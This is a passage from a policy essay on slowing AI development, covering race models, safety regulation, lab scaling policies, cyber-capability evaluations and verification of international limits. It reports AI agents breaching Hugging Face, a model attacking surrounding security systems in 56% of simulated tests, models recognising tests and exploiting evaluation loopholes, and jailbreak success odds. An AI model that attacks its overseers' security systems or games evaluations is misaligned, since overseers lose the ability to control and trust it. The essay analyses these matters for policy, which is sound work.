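Much also depends on what the safety research produces. Research showing that labs need another month of testing slows the labs that act on it. Research that shortens testing from a month to a day speeds those labs up, so caution puts them at less of a disadvantage. The post mentions the second kind of research among its caveats but builds its main scenario around the first.

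The fourth premise also depends on what a safeguard costs, and seems plausible for expensive safeguards but doubtful for cheap ones. Reckless labs have little reason to refuse a technique that costs almost nothing or improves the product. They have good reason to refuse one that delays a release, and without a law nobody can make them adopt it. According to Wiener's office, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made voluntary commitments to safety testing, so standards can spread beyond the most cautious developer. But labs that make the same commitment could still differ in how thoroughly they test.

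Even if both premises hold, the world does not necessarily become less safe when cautious labs fall behind. In the two-firm race example with k = 1, if one firm holds its own risk at 10% while the other chooses freely, the cautious firm's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 30%. But its rival faces weaker competition and chooses a risk of 23% instead of 33%, and the overall risk of disaster falls to about 19%. The example leaves out the first premise, that a lead reinforces itself, and it includes only one reckless firm. With several, the competitive pressure would ease much less. The post needs those additions to reach its conclusion.

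Supporting the cautious labs directly may not be a reliable remedy. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power for a much more cautious developer typically improves overall safety, but for one that is only somewhat more cautious, it often reduces safety. They define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve, so a breakthrough that persuaded developers that safety was easy would make them less cautious. If they overestimated the breakthrough, they would spend too little on safety.

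### A weak rule on the wrong firms

Rules that apply to everyone would prevent uneven adoption, but they can reduce safety if they are weak and apply to the wrong part of the industry. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue from the final product. In the simplest version of the model, customers pay only for safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

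Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the firms split equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. A regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than before. The general-purpose developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. This costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings it 0.245, barely enough to stay in business. The general-purpose developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

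The loss here is tiny. But however revenue is divided in this version, as long as both firms get a share, some minimum below the unregulated level reduces safety, though no minimum at or above that level can.

Minimum safety levels for both firms can do much better. If the general-purpose developer has to reach 0.5 and the final product 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could not have achieved this by a simple promise, because once the general-purpose developer had spent the money to reach 0.5, the specialist would have maximised its own profit by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device in this situation and suggest that this may help explain why some firms ask for regulation.

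When safeguards get cheaper, a law that once raised safety can start to hold it down. Suppose the law requires a safety level of 0.8, but only for the final product, and the firms would otherwise stop at 0.5. If a technical advance then halves both firms' safety costs, they would reach 1 without any law. With the law in place, the general-purpose developer does better by leaving the work to the specialist, and safety stays at 0.8. To prevent this, legislators would have to raise the minimum as safety gets cheaper.

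The model is relevant to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use AI systems. Under the model, a law that set weak standards for risky uses and left general-purpose developers unregulated would backfire. But the model best fits faults that customers notice and will pay to avoid. It is less useful to legislators concerned about catastrophes that mostly harm people other than the customers, because developers would probably invest too little in preventing those with or without a weak rule.

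### The cost of slowing down

Cheaper monitoring lowers the cost of complying with a law that requires monitoring. But if a law stops developers from building more capable systems, they and their customers lose whatever those systems would have been worth, and no safeguard reduces that loss.

A safety advance may even increase opposition to rules. In the race example, a performance limit of 0.2 is 40% below what firms would have chosen before the breakthrough and 70% below what they would choose afterwards, since better safety techniques make higher performance worth pursuing. The 10% cap on risk holds performance 70% below what firms would choose in both cases, so they are still tempted to break it. But the performance it permits doubles after the breakthrough, so legislators can offer developers more progress under the same rule.

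Cheap auditing might therefore win votes for the audits in the FRONTIER Act but not for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. The ban on CFCs was easier to accept because people could keep their refrigerators. A slowdown would be easier to accept in the same way only if less advanced systems could provide most of what people want from more advanced ones. Otherwise, Andreessen Horowitz's warning about American leadership would apply more strongly to a pause than it did to SB 1047, and cheaper monitoring would not address it.

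## Evaluations as evidence and as a basis for rules

An evaluation can give people a reason to want a rule, while a cheaper safeguard only makes a rule easier to accept. If testers show that a model can break into well-defended computers, legislators who had dismissed the danger may change their minds. Because such a result is evidence of the danger itself, it could raise support for slowing development as well as for requiring safeguards.

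Legislators could also base a rule on evaluations instead of the model size and cost criteria that Newsom objected to in SB 1047. The rule could apply to any model that reaches a certain result on a certain test, and legislators could agree on it even if they disagreed about how soon such a model would exist.

An evaluation used as evidence only has to convince people, and one striking demonstration may do that. But if a rule depends on an evaluation's result, that result has to be the same whoever runs the test, including a company that stands to lose a lot of money from it.

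### From a test to a restriction: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to be placed at that level. In this case, a written threshold led to a restriction.

OpenAI wrote the condition long before the model existed. Its voluntary safety framework dates from December 2023, when it published OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

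- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for a Critical model. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A critique from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as apparently "extremely high", but Astra reached it less than 17 months later.

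OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the benchmark, and Astra might have come across the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

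The classification still required judgement, because the definition requires exploits in "many" systems and a benchmark score can't establish how many that is. OpenAI's published examples come from browsers and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that these were too few, and it could make the same argument under a law with the same wording.

OpenAI introduced the restrictions in stages. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models meant for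 release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. Only a small group of testers would at first get its most advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly block other users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

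The Astra results were only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down. The other was that its own agents had breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, an incident in which Astra played no part. OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the breach. It attributed the restrictions of 7 August and the limits on access to the test results.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own text. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls after the two-week pause. If OpenAI had specified adequate standards by then, this was consistent with the instruction to halt, but OpenAI alone decided whether it had. However, OpenAI reports that the restrictions brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

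### Commitments with a condition attached

OpenAI's rule is an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, an AI risk analyst who now works at Anthropic, developed the idea with METR in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first version of its own policy that September, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*.

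Karnofsky hoped that such a policy would push a company to have safeguards ready in time, since falling short of its own standard would be embarrassing. Regulators could then adopt practices that companies had already tried. Karnofsky also expected a much broader consensus for a conditional pause than for an immediate one, because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also worked on the idea, argued in 2023 that adopting these policies would make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had serious reservations if he had expected the opposite.

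But a conditional promise to pause costs a company least when the condition seems unlikely to be met. Suppose a pause would cost $10 billion and executives see a 5% chance that a model will trigger one (both figures are invented). The promise then has an expected cost of $500 million, which may be worth paying for a good reputation. Once a model reaches the threshold, keeping the promise costs the full $10 billion. A company that was willing to risk the smaller amount may back out unless a law holds it to its promise.

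Critics objected from the start that if-then commitments would replace regulation. They wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and that governments should limit the computing power used for training. They thought if-then commitments gave everyone a reason to wait for test results. The commitments also drew skilled people and money into evaluation work, which one critic estimated took up around 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding. Karnofsky replies that he has seen roughly no political appetite for limits on the size of training runs, and that this counts even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. Neither side can show what the same people and money would have achieved in direct advocacy.

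The policies did spread. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and notes that a few jurisdictions are turning some of these practices into legal requirements. Karnofsky thinks much of the most promising legislation amounts to a duty to have such a policy. He does not think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a practice is feasible without holding the industry back. If he is right, if-then commitments gave legislators something to require but did little to build the political will to slow development.

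### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version turns the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, while Anthropic itself promises to publish regular risk reports and a plan for reducing risk. The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models once another company has released such models, and reports that many outsiders consider this a broken promise.

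Karnofsky, who worked on the revision, says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. But some outsiders recall Anthropic's staff describing the pledge to them as binding. METR's original proposal did allow a developer to go ahead if less careful rivals were close behind, as long as it told its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. Anthropic changed its policy without making such a declaration, and Karnofsky doesn't think its systems had yet become highly dangerous.

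One of his reasons for the change is that tests can leave the level of risk unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Inconclusive results like these can justify a safeguard that a company can afford, but they are unlikely to persuade a government to stop an industry.

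Another reason is that a threshold can distort the test. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next level of danger within two years, and the old policy seemed to require security against hackers backed by foreign states by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security without a pause, possibly of years, or restrictions that would amount to one. He feared that staff would be under constant pressure to argue either that a model fell below the threshold or that its safeguards met the standard. When more depends on a test under a rule, the developer has a stronger motive to find a reassuring result, which makes that result weaker evidence.

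Anthropic dealt with this by making less depend on the result. Later in the year, its chief executive proposed the alternative, which is to have someone other than the developer make the judgement.

The old policy had some success where its goals were achievable. Karnofsky believes it made Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals, stronger in the areas it targeted. The effect of the change on political will is unknown. Karnofsky says it sends regulators the true message that companies won't do the most demanding things on their own. His critics answer that a company that believed this should say it far more loudly.

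### What governments did after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited its release because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. Political interest in AI safety was low at the time. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recalled that Vice President JD Vance had told an international summit in early 2025 that he was not there to talk about AI safety. She suggested that a "stunning new capability" might revive political interest.

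There is written evidence that an evaluation influenced what British officials did. On 15 April, two ministers warned business leaders in a letter that AI was changing the threat they faced (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). According to The Record, the letter cited a test by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found Mythos "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". The communications regulator, Ofcom, also linked to the test when it told operators of essential services what it expected of them (Black, *Ofcom letter to operators of an essential service*).

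Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that AISI's finding carried weight partly because the institute was independent of Anthropic and had run the same kinds of test since 2023. It could therefore compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. This fits Whittlestone's advice to build up governments' ability to monitor AI even when they care little about safety, because that ability also serves their interest in innovation and national security. AISI stressed that its tests were significantly limited as a guide to real attacks. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and others cautioned that early claims about Mythos might overstate the immediate threat.

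But British officials addressed both letters to possible victims of cyberattacks, not to AI developers. The evaluation gave them a reason to ask for better defences, which is very different from requiring safeguards in the models themselves.

In the United States, the policy change was larger, but its connection to any test is harder to prove. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

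Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the order as a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything that might impede AI. But a federal testing centre already had voluntary agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so the order was not a complete break.

The order does not establish whether Mythos caused the change. It mentions new national security considerations but names no model or test. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement alarmed Washington, and Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls Mythos part of the motivation. Both accounts are plausible and fit the timing, but the president did not give these reasons in the order. They also trace the alarm to Anthropic's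 own findings rather than a government evaluation. Anthropic held back a product it could have sold more widely, which may have made its findings more convincing than a test score alone.

Trump's concern about competition with China worked against stricter rules. He withdrew an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies, and the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. The final order also states that its testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It therefore provides for testing but, unlike a full if-then rule, sets no binding consequence for the results. Critics quoted in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) warned that the order might offer only "performative reassurances" while changing little about how companies release models.

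Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, the apparent reason was a tip from another company that foreign adversaries might get past the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. If so, evidence of a weak safeguard led to the toughest federal measure of these weeks, before anyone could have set up the official tests. Some observers suspected a connection with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the administration's allies denied any link.

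Mythos had a clearer effect on Anthropic's position. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the model and other recent evidence had made the risks "undeniable". He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly which dangers to test for, so a detailed law might have missed the most important ones. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Computing power would determine which models need testing, and the government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk.

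This answers part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because a model's size would determine only whether it is tested, and the test would inform the decision. However, Amodei is describing his own reasons, and Anthropic, like DuPont, might also profit from regulation.

In both countries, new measures on defence and testing followed alarming findings within weeks. None of these measures limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

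### How much a good result should reassure

Mythos and Astra became political news because testers found something alarming. Showing that a danger is absent, as a passed test is meant to do, is much harder. A calculation shows why this matters for political will. Suppose legislators think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. The table shows what they should believe after the test, depending on how many dangerous models it catches (all figures are invented).

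| Share of dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a bad result | Chance of danger after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 56% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |

If legislators believe that the test catches 90% of dangerous models when it really catches half, they will be only modestly wrong about a model that fails. But they will think a model that passes has a 3% chance of being dangerous when the chance is really 12%, and this unwarranted reassurance could make a useful law lose support. A test can therefore be a sound basis for restricting a model even if it is too weak to justify approving one.

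The real share is unknown, and there are reasons to think it has fallen. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Good results from recent models may deserve less trust than those from older ones, but the companies that publish them have no particular reason to stress this.

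A further problem is that a model can pass every test and still misbehave in use. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built simulated tasks that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but if a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail about 10,000 times in a million similar tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is less certain as models get better at recognising tests.

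OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. If refusals were the only protection and each attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would still have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI has other layers, such as software that detects misuse, so the true chance should be lower. But the refusal rate doesn't show how much misuse the whole system prevents.

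Evidence from real use would be more conclusive than such estimates, but there is little of it. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it bases this on tests it ran afterwards. Developers can count the attacks they block but can't easily count those they miss, so a legislator who sees only the number blocked will tend to overrate the safeguard.

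A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Better evaluations ease it only if decision makers know how far to trust a good result.

### Amodei's plan for pacing development

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on how to slow the development of advanced AI. The first step it proposes is to place outside evaluators in the leading companies. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, they would have offices, access badges, company laptops and what Amodei calls "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

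Embedded evaluators would address the conflict of interest in Anthropic's old policy, since people who do not profit from a release would help judge it. They could also watch how a company trains and uses its models day to day, which a test shortly before release cannot show. The pilot review by METR and Redwood Research in October found several further weaknesses at OpenAI, which suggests that outsiders with access can discover things a company has missed.

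The next step is coordination among the leading companies, with help from democratic governments, on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". After that would come agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei ranks these by difficulty:

1. A ban on certain obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Tests for dangers such as cyberattacks before release, possibly through a global standards body.
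3. A speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.
4. A substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause.

It is reasonable to think the first step will lead to others. A company can take it without anyone's permission, and OpenAI matched it within days. Karnofsky observes that legislators prefer to require what companies already do, so embedded evaluators could become a legal requirement. Their findings could then give companies and governments shared facts on which to base standards. Amodei also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, told AP that senators from both parties had begun to advance forms of oversight.

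The argument against is that the later steps are much harder for companies to accept. A company can admit evaluators and keep developing at full speed, whereas a limit on progress requires a continuing sacrifice and works only if its rivals accept it too. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warns that outside auditing remains voluntary and under the companies' control until they settle and publish the terms. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few large American companies agree on standards and speed limits under an antitrust waiver. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, considers the necessary cooperation between countries "highly unrealistic" at present. Trump's opposition and the race with China are also obstacles, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to go public.

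The history of if-then commitments supports the sceptics. Those policies were also supposed to be a first step, but legislators adopted the documentation requirements and left out the pause. The same might happen with embedded evaluators. Their presence might even reduce support for a slowdown, if the public took it as proof that someone had the problem under control.

Altman's version of pacing also differs from Amodei's. He thinks AI development should continue, but more slowly than it could, because safety measures such as monitoring use significant resources. On that account, the safeguards slow development by using those resources. If researchers cut the overhead of monitoring from 20% of the computing power it covers to 1%, most of that slowdown would disappear without any change in political will. An agreed limit on the rate of progress would still apply if safeguards needed fewer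 resources, but each party would want to know that the others were keeping to it, and evaluators inside two American companies could not tell them what was happening in a Chinese data centre.

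## Verification and agreements to slow development

A government that wants to slow AI may still refuse to if it thinks a rival will carry on in secret. Verification addresses that fear by letting each side check what the other is doing, which cheaper safeguards don't do. Evaluations may convince a government that advanced AI is dangerous, but that could make it more afraid of a rival building it first.

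AI companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many of their leaders think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but no lab can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, partly because a government can inspect every company in its country and punish any that cheats. Nobody has that authority over both the United States and China.

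### When mutual restraint is stable

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith doubts that the AI race has to work this way. He imagines two countries, each of which puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, a country has good reason to rush too, since winning lowers the risk and lets it shape the world if humanity survives. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which can easily outweigh the benefit of winning. The outcome is therefore stable whether both countries rush or both hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

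Whether restraint is stable depends on how much each country would dislike a world led by the other. Suppose, using invented values, that extinction is worth 0 to a country, a surviving world that it leads is worth 1, and one that its rival leads is worth v. If neither rushes, the surviving world is worth the average, (1 + v)/2. If its rival holds back, a country gets 0.5 by rushing and 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 by holding back, so it prefers to hold back if v is more than 1/9.

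In practice, a country can't be sure what its rival is doing. The table shows how strongly a country can suspect its rival of rushing and still have reason to hold back, assuming that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Value of a world led by the rival | Highest chance of secret rushing at which holding back is still better |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
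| 0.1 | None: the country would rush even against a rival that held back |

Countries that could tolerate each other's leadership hardly need verification, while more hostile ones need it for reassurance. In the last row, each country would gain by cheating, but both still prefer mutual restraint to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance isn't enough, but verification can still deter cheating. Even if v is 0, so that a rival's victory is as bad as extinction, mutual restraint is worth 0.45 to each country, undetected cheating 0.5 and an open race 0.25. A country therefore does worse by cheating than by restraint if there is more than a one-in-five chance that its rival will notice in time to join the race on equal terms.

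All of this assumes that both governments believe the risk figures. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't take the danger seriously may not want a slowdown even if everyone else joins it. Verification wouldn't change such a government's mind, though evidence of the danger might.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their own side in a war. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state could always prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors.

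A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the condition for deterrence in Coe and Vaynman's model is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λ · G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer a state for complying, which a state that cheats loses when the other side finds out. G is the gain from arming successfully, compared with getting caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

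With S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1 (again invented values), monitoring has to catch at least 63% of unsuccessful secret attempts if an attempt has a 20% chance of success per period, but only 22% if the chance is 10%. Slowing down cheating can therefore help a deal as much as improving inspections. Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring doesn't weaken the inspected side, some level of monitoring short of perfect is always enough.

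The security requirement sets an upper limit on τ, and no deal is possible if that limit is below the level needed for deterrence. Coe and Vaynman think this happened with Iraq. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and security offices because it feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

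Technology can help with both requirements. An attempt to freeze the superpowers' arsenals failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to satellites, which let each side watch the other's missiles. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials signed the treaty knowing that this system could miss some violations.

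Data centres are hard to inspect. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or do military work, and dual-use equipment generally needs closer inspection. But close inspection could expose the military work or let a rival steal a valuable model. An AI equivalent of the missile sensor would report only whether a chip was doing forbidden work.

### How to check a limit on AI training

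The most detailed proposal for such checks comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

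| Task | What inspectors could use today | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Locate existing chips | Sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections | Confidence that no large stock remains hidden |
| Account for new chips | Records from a small number of manufacturers, export licences and customer checks | Tracking chips after resale |
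| Inspect sites | Continuous physical access | Methods that protect the site's other secrets |
| Confirm declared workloads | On-site checks that chips are running existing models, not training new ones | Tamper-resistant features in chips and remote proof of what a chip is doing |

Under the draft, owners could not keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Small hidden clusters could therefore evade the approval requirement quite easily, but not the ban.

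The United States already does some chip accounting, though its purpose is to keep advanced chips from China. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires American suppliers to get permission before selling such chips to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. At the speed assumed above, 330 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks, so a treaty would need to account for much smaller groups of chips. Existing controls also have gaps. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that Nvidia sold advanced chips to firms suspected of redirecting them to China.

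Confirming what chips are doing is the least developed of the four tasks. In principle, an inspector could use remote attestation to check from a distance what software a chip is running. Scher and colleagues think this technology is at an early stage and would not reveal hidden chips, so they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Better chip features would allow fewer inspections and more freedom to use the chips for safe work, so research on them could ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

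### Two plans and the political will they assume

Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they say the political will for it does not exist. The halt it calls for could last for decades, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. They expect leaders who understand the danger to agree, because even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade them. Until then, they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter limits as support grows.

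In this plan, the political will to slow development comes from something other than verification, but verification has to be ready when that will appears. Scher and colleagues worry that verification will get harder in the meantime, as chips spread and governments build secret facilities.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. "Plan A" is also Greenblatt's name for his tier of strong international cooperation. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course rather than predicting it, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

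Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that Plan A restricts software and lets hardware grow. Companies are allowed to look for better algorithms but have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. The United States and China each place nearly all their data centres within the other's reach, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips run only while they receive encrypted messages from the rival country. If either side detects a violation, it is supposed to cut off the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

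The two plans require different kinds of political will. MIRI asks governments to give up more capable AI for a very long time. Plan A lets them keep expanding their computing power, which may win more domestic support, but it requires them to leave much of their economy vulnerable to a rival and be prepared to carry out a ruinous threat. Verification makes either sacrifice more acceptable, though no smaller, by giving each government grounds to believe that the other is making the same one.

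### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

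The letter does not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they do not want a pause but want to be able to have one later with a third party's support. One OpenAI employee signed but said he did not favour stopping. A request for verification tools can thus unite people who disagree about whether to use them, though it commits them to less than a request to slow down would. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for "softpedaling" the danger and objected to language that could refer either to today's security failures or to human extinction.

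The letter is good evidence of support for having the option to slow development, but much weaker evidence of support for using it. It also does not show that progress in verification raised political will, since the signatories were complaining that the tools did not exist. The breach and the prospect of automated AI research seem to have alarmed them more. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed, including many senior people.

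Amodei's September proposal also included international limits as a later step. That month, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's coming meeting. In November, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Governments can evidently make promises about AI without verification when the promises require little of them, but a slowdown would require much more.

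### The nuclear test ban

The long effort to ban nuclear tests is a useful case for judging whether better verification produces agreement, because detection improved greatly while the proposed ban changed little.

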